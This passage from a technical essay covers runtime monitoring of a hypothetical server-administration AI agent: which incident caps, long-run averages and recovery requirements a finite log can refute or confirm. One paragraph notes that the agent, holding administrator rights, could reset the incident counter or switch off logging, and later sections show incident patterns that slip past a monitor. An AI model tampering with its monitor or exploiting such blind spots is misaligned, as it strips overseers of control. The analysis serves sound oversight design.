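This technique works for some requirements that are not safety requirements. Ligatti and colleagues proved that it works for every requirement under which an endless run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are acceptable as they stand. Their result also requires that a computer can tell which prefixes are acceptable and that the empty record is one of them. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2011), in *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?*, started from a different condition, that every unacceptable endless run has a longest acceptable prefix,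 which the monitor can release while holding back the rest. They proved that the requirements satisfying this condition are exactly the *response* requirements, a class that includes "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgement".

The recovery requirement has the same form, so a monitor could in principle enforce it even though no log can refute it. The monitor would hold back every command that takes the service down until the agent had also ordered the command that brings it back. This might work for planned restarts, but a crash is not a command, so the monitor cannot hold it back. Ligatti and colleagues mention a similar limit. A monitor cannot pretend to send an email and then wait to see how the agent handles the reply, because no reply will come until the monitor sends the email.

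Even these stronger monitors cannot enforce "The agent's total harm is finite". Falcone and colleagues discuss the requirement that from some point on only the event *a* occurs. If *a* is a clean step and *b* an incident, this means the agent causes only finitely many incidents. The endless sequence *a, b, a, b, …* violates the requirement, but every prefix that ends in *a* is acceptable on its own, so there is no longest acceptable prefix.

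A monitor could still guarantee a finite total by capping incidents at 50, but it would not be transparent, because it would also interfere with an agent that would cause 51 incidents and then no more. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter rule always enforces the original one, but that it may also forbid acceptable behaviour, and that the strictest rule forbids everything.

### Blocking the step that would break the cap

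To block the action that would break the cap, the monitor has to know something about the action's cost in advance. Let $m(a)$ be an upper limit on the cost of action $a$. After $n$ steps, the monitor allows $a$ only if

$$C_n + m(a) \le B,$$

and otherwise replaces it with an action that costs nothing. The total starts at 0, an allowed action cannot take it above $B$, and a replacement leaves it unchanged, so the agent never breaks the cap.

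If the monitor can measure an action's effect on the total only afterwards, the agent can exceed the cap by a lot. Suppose the cap is 50 minutes of downtime, the total is 45, and the agent starts a database migration that takes the service down for 30 minutes, bringing the total to 75. If all the monitor has beforehand is an upper limit of 30 minutes per action, it can guarantee the cap only by blocking every risky action once the total is above 20, which may leave nearly 30 minutes of the allowance unused.

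For the server agent, each step adds at most 1 to the total, so the monitor can allow everything until the 50th incident. After that, it must block every action that might cause another, and these can be hard to identify. Deleting an old log file, for example, may cause an incident if somebody still needs the file. The safe choice is to allow only actions known to be harmless, such as reading a file.

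The replacement action must also add nothing to the total. Stopping the agent halfway through a migration may leave the database unusable, which is itself an incident. If the total measures downtime, stopping the agent during an outage lets the total keep rising while nobody repairs the service. The monitor therefore has to allow a migration to start only if the remaining allowance covers the worst case of finishing or undoing it.

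Finally, Schneider assumes that the monitor sees every relevant step and that the system cannot tamper with the monitor. The server agent has administrator rights, so it could reset the counter or switch off the logging. The company should keep the monitor on a machine that the agent cannot change, and route all of the agent's commands through the monitor.

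## Long-run averages

A cap on total incidents eventually stops any agent that causes an incident now and then. A company that wants its server agent to keep working can limit the rate instead, as the agent's second requirement does with 1 incident per 1,000 steps in the long run. Research on decision-making agents also uses long-run averages, for rewards. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) describes the long-run average as a useful objective when nothing determines how much less a later reward should count than an earlier one. No finite log can refute or confirm a limit on a long-run average, although it depends on the same count of incidents as a cap, and the limit also needs a careful definition.

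### Upper and lower averages

After $n$ steps the running average is $C_n/n$. The long-run average is the limit of $C_n/n$ as $n$ grows, but this limit may not exist. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, gives an example where it doesn't, with rewards of 1 and 0 in alternating blocks that double in length. With incidents in place of rewards, the run is 1 incident, 2 clean steps, 4 incidents, 8 clean steps, 16 incidents and so on.

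| Steps so far | Incidents so far | Running average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.714 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.333 |
| 31 | 21 | 0.677 |
| 63 | 21 | 0.333 |
| 127 | 85 | 0.669 |

Each block is one step longer than everything before it, so the newest block always makes up more than half of the record and can still move the average a long way. At the end of the $k$-th clean block, the run has $1 + 4 + \dots + 4^{k-1} = (4^k-1)/3$ incidents in $4^k - 1$ steps, which is exactly one third. The next block adds $4^k$ incidents and brings the average to

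$$\frac{(4^{k+1}-1)/3}{2\cdot 4^k-1},$$

which approaches 2/3 as $k$ grows. The running average therefore swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

To describe such a run we need two numbers, the *upper* and the *lower* long-run average:

$$\overline{a} = \limsup_{n\to\infty} \frac{C_n}{n} = \lim_{n\to\infty}\,\sup_{k\ge n}\frac{C_k}{k}, \qquad \underline{a} = \liminf_{n\to\infty} \frac{C_n}{n} = \lim_{n\to\infty}\,\inf_{k\ge n}\frac{C_k}{k}.$$

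The upper average $\overline{a}$ is the limit, as $n$ grows, of the least upper bound on the running averages from step $n$ onwards. The lower average $\underline{a}$ is the limit of the greatest lower bound on the same averages. Both limits always exist, because the first bound never rises and the second never falls, and they are equal exactly when the running average converges. In the doubling run, $\overline{a} = 2/3$ and $\underline{a} = 1/3$, so the run meets a cap of 1/2 on the lower average but breaks the same cap on the upper average.

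The same can happen at realistic rates. Suppose the server agent alternates between bad periods, with 2 incidents per 1,000 steps, and good periods, with none, and each period is twice as long as the one before. Its running average then swings between about 0.67 and 1.33 incidents per 1,000 steps. If its supplier reports the average only at the end of good periods, every reported rate is well under the company's limit.

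The gap between the two averages depends on how fast the blocks grow. Hutter proves a rule for blocks of ones and zeros that gives both averages as limits, provided the limits exist. The lower average is the limit of the share of incidents in an incident block and the clean block after it. The upper average is the limit of their share in an incident block and the clean block before it. In the doubling run, a block of 16 incidents has 32 clean steps after it and 8 before it, so the lower average is 16/48, or 1/3, and the upper average is 16/24, or 2/3. If the blocks have lengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, both shares approach 1/2, and so does the running average. If each block is longer than all earlier blocks combined by a factor that grows without limit, the lower average is 0 and the upper average is 1.

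The incidents in the doubling run fall on exactly those steps whose number has an odd count of binary digits, a pattern number theorists know. *On the limits of comparing subset sizes within ℕ* (2024) gives this set of numbers as an example of a set without a well-defined density. Another of its examples is the set of numbers that begin with the digit 1 in decimal notation, whose share swings between 1/9 and 5/9.

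For a company that wants to limit harm, the upper average is the stricter choice. A limit of $r$ on the upper average means that, for any margin, however small, the running average eventually stays below $r$ plus that margin. The same limit on the lower average only means that the running average keeps returning below $r$ plus the margin, and it may spend long periods far above. For rewards, where the requirement is a minimum, the lower average is stricter. *Mean-payoff Games with Partial Observation* (Hunter, Pauly and colleagues, 2018) studies games in which two players move a token around a graph and collect the numbers on its edges. The player who wants a high average wins only if the lower average reaches a given threshold.

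The requirement on the server agent, as first stated, was that its running average have a limit of at most 1/1,000. This also excludes an agent whose average wanders between 0.2 and 0.4 per 1,000 forever without settling, though the company presumably wouldn't mind such an agent. Requiring the upper average to be at most 1/1,000 is probably closer to what the company wants.

The upper and lower averages agree for many simple systems. A deterministic machine with finitely many states and no outside input must eventually repeat a cycle of states, and its running average settles at the average over that cycle. A machine has to count blocks of unlimited length to produce the doubling run. Hunter and colleagues report a similar result for their games when strategies with finite memory suffice. In those cases, a player who can reach the threshold under one definition can also reach it under the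 other. The server agent receives outside input, so attacks or changes in workload could in principle make its two averages differ.

### Why no prefix settles an average

Take any log of $k$ steps with running total $C_k$, and any continuation. Let $D_m$ be the cost of the first $m$ steps of the continuation. The running average after these steps is

$$\frac{C_k + D_m}{k+m} = \frac{C_k}{k+m} + \frac{m}{k+m}\cdot\frac{D_m}{m}.$$

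The number $C_k$ is fixed, so the first term goes to 0 as $m$ grows, and the factor $m/(k+m)$ goes to 1. The whole run therefore has the same upper and lower averages as the continuation alone. A requirement that depends only on these averages is *prefix independent*, meaning that adding or removing a finite beginning never changes whether a run meets it. Ohlmann and Skrzypczak (2023) remark in *Positionality in Σ⁰₂ and a Completeness Result* that the vast majority of winning conditions in the study of infinite games are prefix independent.

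Any finite log can be followed by an endless clean stretch, which brings the long-run average to 0, or by an endless stretch of incidents, which brings it to 1. So no finite log can refute the rate requirement (a bad prefix) or guarantee it (a good prefix). This holds for every limit from 0 up to, but not including, 1. It also holds whether the limit applies to the upper average, the lower average or a running average that must settle, because the running average settles in both continuations.

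Suppose the agent starts as badly as possible, with 10,000 incidents in its first 10,000 steps. If it never causes another, its running average falls to 100 per 1,000 at step 100,000, to 10 per 1,000 at step 1 million and to 1 per 1,000 at step 10 million. After that it keeps falling towards 0.

The agent can meet the requirement even if it keeps causing incidents. If it causes 1 incident per 2,000 steps after its bad start, its running average falls to the limit shortly before step 20 million. If it causes exactly 1 incident per 1,000 steps, the surplus stays at about 9,990 incidents, but it is spread over more and more steps, so the long-run average is exactly 1 per 1,000. This run meets the requirement, although its running average is above the limit after every step.

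A good record isn't conclusive either. Suppose the agent runs for 10 million steps without an incident and then starts to cause 1 per 500 steps, twice the permitted rate. The running average stays under the limit until step 20 million, so for 10 million steps the log looks satisfactory even though the agent is causing incidents too often.

If the company words its limit as "below 1 per 1,000" instead of "at most 1 per 1,000", a run can break the requirement without its running average ever reaching the limit. An agent that causes incidents at steps 1,001, 2,001, 3,001 and so on has a running average below 1/1,000 after every step, but its long-run average is exactly 1/1,000. Ohlmann and Skrzypczak found that this distinction also affects how much a player must remember in games on infinite graphs. A player who can keep the upper average strictly below a threshold can do so by looking only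 at the token's current position, but may have to remember earlier moves to keep it at or below the threshold.

### What the argument assumes

The proof assumes that any continuation of a log is possible, but it only needs every log to have at least one possible continuation that meets the limit and at least one that breaks it. Knowledge of the system can show that even this weaker assumption is false. Suppose the agent deletes the only copy of a configuration file, and the company knows that without this file at least 1 step in every 500 will cause an incident. The lowest average the agent can still reach is then 2 per 1,000, which is above the limit, so the log refutes the requirement. To draw this conclusion, the company needs a world model from which it can calculate that lowest average.

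The proof also assumes that there is no last step. If the agent will run for exactly 1 million steps, an average of at most 1 incident per 1,000 steps is the same as a cap of 1,000 incidents, and the 1,001st incident refutes it. But Hutter points out that people often don't know a system's lifetime in advance, since how long they let it run may depend on how well it performs. He also shows that an endless horizon can reward delay, using an agent that can collect a single reward, which grows the longer it waits. The agent does best to collect the reward at the last step, but if there is no last step, waiting is always better, so it waits forever and gets nothing. A long-run average allows similar delay, since the server agent can put off its improvement by any finite number of steps and still meet the limit. A company that does not want to fix a lifetime can limit this delay with an allowance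 rule, which caps the running total after every step.

Finally, the requirement concerns this run, not a probability. This matters when chance affects the agent's behavior. Suppose a coin toss at installation decides whether the agent works from a faulty manual. With the faulty manual it causes 2 incidents per 1,000 steps, and with the correct one it causes none. The expected long-run average meets a limit of 1 per 1,000, but the agent has an even chance of causing incidents at twice that rate forever.

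The result can depend on whether we average over time or over chance first. A proof in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (2011) uses the fact that the expected lower average of a run is never greater than the lower limit of the expected running averages. A randomized version of the doubling run shows that it can be smaller. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the run starts with an incident block or has all its incidents and clean steps swapped. The chance of an incident is then 1/2 at every step, so the expected running average is always 1/2. But the lower average is 1/3 however the coin lands, so its expected value is 1/3.

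If the company states its limit as a probability, a log can count as evidence against it. Suppose each step independently has the same unknown probability of causing an incident. If that probability were at most 1/1,000, the chance of 10,000 incidents in the first 10,000 steps would be at most $10^{-30{,}000}$. After seeing such a log, the company could safely reject the claim, though it would be relying on the assumption of independence and would have a tiny chance of being wrong.

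### From verdicts to values

A verdict of "undecided" leaves out how much a log has narrowed the possibilities. After 40 incidents, a cap of 50 is undecided, but the log has ruled out every total below 40. To capture this, we can again give each run a number, such as its total or its upper average. Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç (2023), in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, imagine a "ghost monitor" that observes the run and, after each step, holds the set of all values the run could still have. It can reject a claim about the value once no value in the set satisfies the claim.

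Write $\Phi(r)$ for the value of a run $r$. For values that are ordinary numbers or infinity, the definitions are as follows.

- $\Phi$ is *safe* if, for every wrong claim of the form $\Phi(r) \ge v$, some prefix $u$ of $r$ has $\sup_w \Phi(uw) < v$. The log shows that the value will end up below $v$.
- $\Phi$ is *co-safe* if, for every wrong claim of the form $\Phi(r) \le v$, some prefix $u$ of $r$ has $\inf_w \Phi(uw) > v$. The log shows that the value will end up above $v$.
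- $\Phi$ is *live* if every run whose value is below the highest possible one has a wrong claim $\Phi(r) \ge v$ that no prefix refutes, so that $\sup_w \Phi(uw) \ge v$ for every prefix $u$.
- $\Phi$ is *co-live* if every run whose value is above the lowest possible one has a wrong claim $\Phi(r) \le v$ that no prefix refutes, so that $\inf_w \Phi(uw) \le v$ for every prefix $u$.

If $\Phi$ is 1 for acceptable runs and 0 for all others, "safe" and "live" have the same meanings as for ordinary requirements. The names can be confusing for costs, because the definitions treat high values as good. A cap of 50 incidents is an upper bound on the total, so the total is a co-safe quantity, even though the cap itself is a safety requirement.

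Henzinger and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a system that receives requests and grants them. The response time is the number of clock ticks between a request and its grant.

Once the system has granted one request after 3 ticks, the shortest response time in the run is at most 3, whatever happens later. The log therefore refutes the claim that the shortest time is at least 5. It can't refute the claim that the shortest time is at most 1, because the system may grant a later request immediately. The shortest response time is therefore safe and co-live.

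Like a running total, the longest response time can only grow, so it is co-safe. It is also live, because a log can't refute "at least 100" while a later request may still wait that long.

The average response time is both live and co-live. Boker and colleagues, who extended the theory, prove this with two continuations that are possible after any log. In one, a request stays unanswered while the clock ticks forever, and the average grows to infinity. In the other, the system grants any waiting request and then grants every new one immediately, which brings the average down to 0. So no log can refute either "at least $v$" or "at most $v$" for any finite $v$ above 0.

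A discounted sum multiplies the cost of step $i$ by $\lambda^i$, for a fixed $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and adds the results. It is both safe and co-safe because the steps after step $n$ can together add at most $\lambda^{n+1}/(1-\lambda)$ if each costs at most 1, and this bound shrinks to 0 as $n$ grows.

| Value of the run | Can a log refute a wrong "at least $v$"? | Can a log refute a wrong "at most $v$"? |
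|---|---|---|
| Shortest response time | Yes | No |
| Longest response time | No | Yes |
| Average response time | No | No |
| Total number of incidents | No | Yes |
| Upper or lower average of incidents | No | No |
| Discounted sum of incidents | Yes | Yes |

The ghost monitor can never rule out any value between 0 and 1 for the average number of incidents per step. For any target $v$ in that range, the agent can continue any log so that it has caused $\lfloor mv \rfloor$ further incidents after $m$ further steps, where the brackets mean rounding down. For $v = 1/1{,}000$, this is one incident at every thousandth step. The continuation has the average $v$, and so does the whole run, because the log before it doesn't affect the long-run average. The set of possible values is therefore the same after 10 million steps as before the first. Boker and colleagues prove more generally that every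 prefix-independent quantity is both live and co-live.

Tolerating some error doesn't help. Henzinger and colleagues also define approximate safety, under which the ghost monitor has to reject a wrong claim of "at least $v$" only if the true value is below $v$ by more than a fixed margin. An average of 1 always remains possible, so the margin for the incident average would have to be 1, the width of the whole range.

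Some quantities combine an average with something a log can check. Boker and colleagues give the example of a quantity that equals the average response time as long as no response takes more than $n$ ticks, and drops permanently to 0 if one does. A log can show that the value has dropped to 0, but until then every average from 0 to $n$ remains possible. Similarly, a log could refute the window limit in the company's combined rule but not the average. Boker and colleagues prove that every quantity splits this way into a safe quantity and a live one, and that its value on each run is the smaller of the two.

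## Recovery without a deadline

The server agent's recovery requirement, that the service come back after every outage, has a very common form. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, collected 555 formal requirements from at least 35 sources. The most common pattern, with 245 examples, requires that one event or state always lead to another. Only 8 of these examples required the second to come at the next step. People wrote these requirements for model checkers and similar tools, not for monitors.

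People also say "the system recovers" to mean something weaker or stronger than the recovery requirement, and a log can settle only some of these claims.

### Four meanings of "recovers"

The log marks each step as up or down. In temporal logic, $\mathsf{F}$ ("eventually") means "now or at some later step", and $\mathsf{G}$ ("always") means "now and at every later step". $\wedge$ means "and", and $\rightarrow$ means "if … then". "Intact" means "no past damage remains".

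| Name | In words | Formula | Can a log refute it? | Can a log confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recovery | At least one outage ends | $\mathsf{F}(\text{down} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{up})$ | No | Yes |
| Recovery requirement | Every outage ends | $\mathsf{G}(\text{down} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\text{up})$ | No | No |
| Lasting recovery | From some point on, the service stays up | $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,\text{up}$ | No | No |
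| Full repair | From some point on, the service stays up and no past damage remains | $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}(\text{up} \wedge \text{intact})$ | Depends on "intact" | Depends on "intact" |

To prove the answers for the first three rows, let $u$ be any log, and write $x^\omega$ for $x$ repeated forever.

- One recovery: the continuation $u\,\text{down}\,\text{up}^\omega$ contains an outage that ends, so no log refutes the requirement. A log confirms it as soon as an up step follows a down step. Until then it is undecided, because $u\,\text{down}^\omega$ would break it.
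- Recovery requirement: $u\,\text{up}^\omega$ meets it and $u\,\text{down}^\omega$ breaks it, so no log refutes or confirms it.
- Lasting recovery: the same two continuations work, since the service stays up forever in one and down forever in the other.

A company that imposes all three at once still has a list that no log can refute, because $u\,\text{down}\,\text{up}^\omega$ meets all of them.

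*A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) classifies requirements by how often a good thing must happen. For one recovery, the service must be "up" at least once. For the recovery requirement, it must be up infinitely often, so it must keep returning to "up" however long the run. For lasting recovery, it must stay up from some point on.

A log can settle "at least once" but not the other two requirements, as counting steps shows. Amjad and colleagues point out that a log can confirm "at least $i$ times" for any fixed $i$, but "infinitely often" combines these requirements for every $i$. After 199,000 up steps, a log has confirmed the first 199,000 requirements, and infinitely many remain. Lasting recovery requires that the number of down steps have some limit but doesn't specify it, so no log can settle that requirement either.

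*From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2018) develops a version of temporal logic that grades how far a run falls short of "always". The paper's five simple example runs, applied to the service, show how the requirements differ.

| Run | One recovery | Recovery requirement | Lasting recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up forever | Broken | Met | Met |
| Down for one step, then up forever | Met | Met | Met |
| Down, up, down, up, and so on | Met | Met | Broken |
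| Up for one step, then down forever | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Down forever | Broken | Broken | Broken |

If the service never goes down, the agent meets the recovery requirement without restoring anything, because the requirement applies only when the service is down. A log with no outages is therefore no evidence that the agent can end one. To find out whether it can, the company could take the service down on purpose and see whether the agent restores it. Manna and Pnueli describe a similar gap in a specification that forbids two processes from using a shared resource at the same time. A program satisfies that specification even if neither process ever gets the resource.

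### What counts as repaired

Suppose an outage corrupts some customer records and exposes others to outsiders. Whether a log can refute the requirement of full repair depends on how the company defines "intact".

The company could define "intact" by a logged check, such as whether the customer records match the last good backup. Full repair then behaves like lasting recovery, because after any log the service could stay up forever with every check passing, or stay down forever.

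If the company instead decides that a leak can never count as repaired, the first leak in the log refutes full repair, whatever the agent does later.

If "intact" instead means that nobody outside still knows or uses the leaked data, two histories can produce the same log even though the damage remains in only one of them. A run contains only observed steps, so full repair is then not a requirement on runs, and even an infinite log would not show whether the damage remains.

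*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for saying that an AI agent's action can be exactly undone. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A company can check the backup and the agent's access rights, but its server log will rarely show what outsiders have done.

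Even a check that the log records can give the wrong answer. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent created a database table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but it also destroyed the other person's row. A stricter comparison can fail for a harmless reason. In another test, deleting the new table left behind an empty table that the database uses for its own bookkeeping. Waghmare and Sufi therefore specify in advance what they compare, which for this database is the tables and their rows but not how the file is laid out on disk. The company would need to be as specific, and also to say how the check treats legitimate changes made since the backup.

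### An outage that has lasted a year

Suppose the service has been down for a year, or 525,600 steps at one step a minute. The log still does not refute the recovery requirement, because the service could come back at the next step and stay up forever. That run would meet both the recovery requirement and lasting recovery. The same holds however long the outage has lasted, because $\mathsf{F}\,\text{up}$ sets no limit on the wait. Bauer (2010) remarks in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* that a monitor would need an infinite sequence of observations to know that a request is never answered.

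Most people would still say that the agent has failed, partly because they have a deadline in mind. According to Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi's *From Liveness to Promptness*, designers tend to read "eventually" as "within $k$ steps" for some $k$ that they do not know. If the company meant "within a day", the 1,441st consecutive down step refuted that requirement, and the outage has since refuted every other version with a deadline shorter than a year. But the company did not write a deadline into the requirement.

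The company also can't assume that a system that always recovers does so by some fixed time. Kupferman and colleagues give an example of a system that works normally for any length of time, may fail for a single step, and then works forever. Every run recovers permanently, but the failure can come arbitrarily late, so there is no step by which it is sure to be over in every run.

The other reason is knowledge of the system. The company may know that a separate program tries to restart the service every minute and usually succeeds within five minutes. If each attempt independently had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the probability of a year of failures, 525,600 in a row, would be below $10^{-228}$. After such a year, the company should conclude that the restart program does not work as expected. Someone could still repair the program or start the service by hand next week.

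The company can still replace the agent because a year is too long to wait, even though it has not shown that the service would never have recovered.

### Damage that nobody can reverse

Even when damage makes recovery impossible, the log refutes the recovery requirement only if the company knows enough to rule recovery out. Suppose the agent deletes the only copy of the key that decrypts the company's database, and the service cannot start without it. If every continuation counts as possible, the log does not refute the requirement, because the next entry could still be "up". The log refutes it once the key is gone and the service is down, provided the company knows that no other copy exists and that the service needs the key.

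Definitions of irreversibility likewise depend on what can still happen. In classical planning, as *POLAR* (2026) explains, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state that preceded it. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn without a human to reset them, uses a simulator to test whether a robot can return from a given state to its normal starting conditions. A record of the robot's past lacks the simulator's information about possible futures.

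But the label "irreversible" does not always mean that recovery is impossible. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how AI agents can revise their work midway, applies it when no way of compensating for an action exists or when the cost is prohibitive. Only the first condition rules out recovery, because a prohibitively expensive repair is still a possible continuation unless the company also caps its cost. Waghmare and Sufi ask what the agent can restore with its own access rights, so a colleague with more access might still undo an action that the agent cannot. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that very few systems can undo external effects such as payments or deletions, but this does not show that nobody else can repair the damage.

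### A system switched off during an outage

If the company switches off both the agent and the service during an outage, extending the run by repeating its final state forever gives an endless outage, which breaks the recovery requirement. Manna and Pnueli also allow a run to be extended with dummy steps. If these are neither up nor down, the requirement is still broken, because no up step ever follows.

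But the log refutes the requirement only if the company knows that the shutdown is permanent. A final entry that reads "service permanently retired" would be enough if the company takes it to rule out a restart.

The two ways of extending a run can give different results if the service was up when the company retired it. Repeating "up" meets both the recovery requirement and lasting recovery. Adding dummy steps also meets the recovery requirement, because every outage ended, but it breaks lasting recovery as written, because the service is not up during a dummy step. A company that wants retirement to count as an acceptable end can write $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{down}$ instead, where $\neg$ means "not".

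If the company switches off only the agent and an employee then restarts the service, the run can still meet the recovery requirement, because the requirement does not specify who has to end an outage.

### Slower every time

An agent can meet the recovery requirement forever while its service becomes useless. Suppose the first outage lasts 2 minutes, the next 4, the next 8, and so on, with one day of normal service after each. The 10th outage lasts about 17 hours, the 20th about two years and the 30th more than 2,000 years. By the end of the day after the 20th outage, the service has been up for only 1.4% of the time, and this share keeps falling towards zero. Yet every outage ends, so the run meets the requirement.

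*Prompt Delay* (2016) notes that requiring every request to eventually get a response does not bound the waiting time. Each outage in the example has a finite length, but no single limit covers them all. Kupferman and colleagues exclude such behaviour by adding a "prompt eventually" operator to temporal logic. A system satisfies a requirement with this operator only if a single bound $k$ limits the waiting time in all its runs.

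Requiring only that some such bound exist would not help someone who has just a log, and neither does a cap with no figure. After the 20th outage, the service could stay up forever, in which case a bound of about two years would cover the whole run, or the outages could keep doubling, in which case no bound would cover it.

Knowing that a system has finitely many states does imply a bound on how long an outage can last. If a system with $n$ possible states stays down for more than $n$ steps, it must pass through some state twice. It could then repeat the steps between the two visits forever and never recover, as Kupferman and colleagues argue for waits of this kind. So if every possible run meets the recovery requirement, no outage can last more than $n$ steps. Recovery times can grow without limit only if the number of possible states is unlimited, for instance because the database keeps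 growing. For a real server the bound is far too large to be useful, since a single gigabyte of memory can be in $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ different states.

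## Which requirements a monitor can ever decide

A monitor for the recovery requirement would run forever without a verdict, because no log can refute or confirm that requirement. A monitor for the cap can report a breach but never compliance. It is therefore worth working out which verdicts a monitor could reach before building it. Researchers call a requirement "monitorable" if a monitor for it can be useful, but they have no generally accepted definition. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* that some requirements are monitorable under one published definition but not under another.

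### Three meanings of "monitorable"

Several definitions go back to a condition that the computer scientists Pnueli and Zaks stated for a single log in 2006. A requirement is monitorable after a log if some finite continuation of that log refutes or confirms it. This leaves open which logs have to satisfy the condition, and Aceto and colleagues found that people have read it both as "some log" and as "every log". Amjad and colleagues define both versions and a stricter one, and prove in Isabelle how the three are related:

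- A requirement is *weakly monitorable* if at least one log refutes or confirms it.
- It is *BLS-monitorable*, after Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, if every log has a finite continuation that refutes or confirms it.
- It is *strongly monitorable* if every run has a prefix that refutes or confirms it.

(The requirements that accept every run or no run count as monitorable in all three senses.) The differences are easier to see if we collect the runs on which a monitor stays silent forever:

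$$U = \{\, r \in \Omega : \text{no prefix of } r \text{ refutes or confirms } R \,\}.$$

$R$ is weakly monitorable if $U$ is not the whole of $\Omega$. It is BLS-monitorable if no log has all its continuations in $U$, and strongly monitorable if $U$ is empty. So strong monitorability implies BLS-monitorability, which implies weak monitorability.

Suppose the company requires that the agent's first step be a full backup and that the service return after every outage. Any other first step refutes the requirement, so it is weakly monitorable. But if the agent does start with a backup, only the recovery requirement is left, and no continuation of the log can refute or confirm it. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart call such a log *ugly*. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, argue that a monitor for such a requirement is still worth having, provided it can detect an ugly log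 and stop. The usual monitor is a machine with finitely many states, each labelled "refuted", "confirmed" or "inconclusive". It should stop when it enters a state from which it cannot reach a "refuted" or "confirmed" state. Their example is a rover that inspects a nuclear facility, and they note that such systems may have little memory and computing power to spare for a monitor that has become useless.

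Weak monitorability can disappear when requirements are combined. Take these two:

- The first step is a backup, or the service returns after every outage.
- The first step is not a backup, or the service returns after every outage.

The first step of the run always confirms one of them, but together they amount to the recovery requirement, which no monitor can decide from any log. By contrast, Amjad and colleagues prove that joining finitely many BLS-monitorable requirements with "and" or "or", or negating one, always gives another BLS-monitorable requirement.

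The trial-period requirement of at most 10 incidents in the first 1,000 steps is strongly monitorable, because every run gets a verdict by step 1,000. A requirement is strongly monitorable exactly when it is both a safety requirement and a guarantee requirement. If only finitely many kinds of step are possible, every strongly monitorable requirement has a fixed step by which all runs are decided. If there were no such step, there would be undecided logs of every length. At least one of the finitely many possible first steps would then begin undecided logs of every length, at least one second step would continue it in the same way, and so on. These steps would form a run that never gets a verdict, which strong monitorability rules out.

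This result depends on treating runs as endless. Aceto and colleagues also count a run that stops as complete, and then a monitor can catch every violation and confirm every acceptable run only if the requirement accepts everything or nothing. This is because the monitor has to judge the empty run before the first step. If the empty run is acceptable, the monitor has to confirm it, and because verdicts are permanent, this confirms every other run too. If the empty run is unacceptable, the monitor has to reject every run for the same reason.

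### What a monitor guarantees

Aceto and colleagues suggest asking what we want a monitor to guarantee instead of looking for one correct definition of monitorability. More requirements are monitorable if we accept weaker guarantees.

A monitor must at least be *sound*, meaning that it never outputs a wrong verdict. Every requirement has a sound monitor, because one that never outputs anything is sound. An *informative* monitor reaches a verdict on at least one run, and a *persistently informative* one can still reach a verdict after any log. A *violation-complete* monitor catches every violation, and a *satisfaction-complete* one confirms every acceptable run.

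Violation-completeness is the guarantee that matters to a company worried about harm, and on endless runs only safety requirements allow it. Other requirements may still allow a different guarantee. In an example from Aceto and colleagues, "No failure ever occurs, and success eventually comes" has a persistently informative monitor, because a failure could still occur after any log and refute the requirement. But the monitor misses every run with neither a failure nor a success, and it can never confirm that a run complies.

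Doron Peled and Klaus Havelund classify requirements by violations and compliance separately, which gives six classes. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, restate these classes in a logic of what an observer can know. A requirement is always, sometimes or never finitely refutable, depending on whether all, some or none of its violations can be detected from a finite log. It is also always, sometimes or never finitely satisfiable, depending on whether all, some or none of the acceptable runs have a finite beginning that guarantees compliance. The cap is always refutable and never satisfiable, while "a full backup at some point" is never refutable and always satisfiable. The recovery requirement is never refutable and never satisfiable. Always refutable requirements are also called safety properties, always satisfiable ones guarantee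 properties, and never refutable ones liveness properties.

All these definitions assume that the log is accurate. Ferguson and colleagues also show that if up to $l$ entries may be corrupted, the log must contain $k+l$ events before a monitor can be certain that $k$ occurred. If up to 5 entries in the server log may be wrong, a monitor can be certain that the cap of 50 has been broken only once the log shows 56 incidents.

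### Monitorable, but some violations never show

The company's combined rule allows at most 3 incidents in any 1,000 consecutive steps and a long-run average of at most 1 per 1,000. It is BLS-monitorable because, after any log that meets the window limit, four incidents in a row would refute the rule. A tool that checks for BLS-monitorability would accept the rule without a warning.

Yet the monitor never reaches a verdict on the agent that causes incidents at steps 100, 400 and 700 of every 1,000, three times the permitted average. It also can't stop early under the rule Ferrando and Cardoso propose, because at every step the agent could still go on to breach the window limit. BLS-monitorability guarantees only that some continuation of the run would produce a verdict, and this agent's actual run never produces one.

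Any requirement can be made BLS-monitorable by adding an alternative that the system could still satisfy after any log. Amjad and colleagues use this method to show that some BLS-monitorable requirements are not finite combinations of safety and guarantee requirements. For the server agent, one such requirement is "at most 1 incident per 1,000 steps in the long run, or the agent prints a test page at some point". After any log, the agent could print a test page, which would confirm the requirement. But no log can refute it, so the fact that it is BLS-monitorable doesn't help the company catch a high incident rate.

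Peled and Havelund's classes are more informative here, because they classify the combined rule as only sometimes refutable. A monitor will miss exactly those violating runs that are in the requirement's safety part, $\bar R$, but not in the requirement $R$ itself. For the combined rule, these are the runs that stay within the window limit but exceed the average limit.

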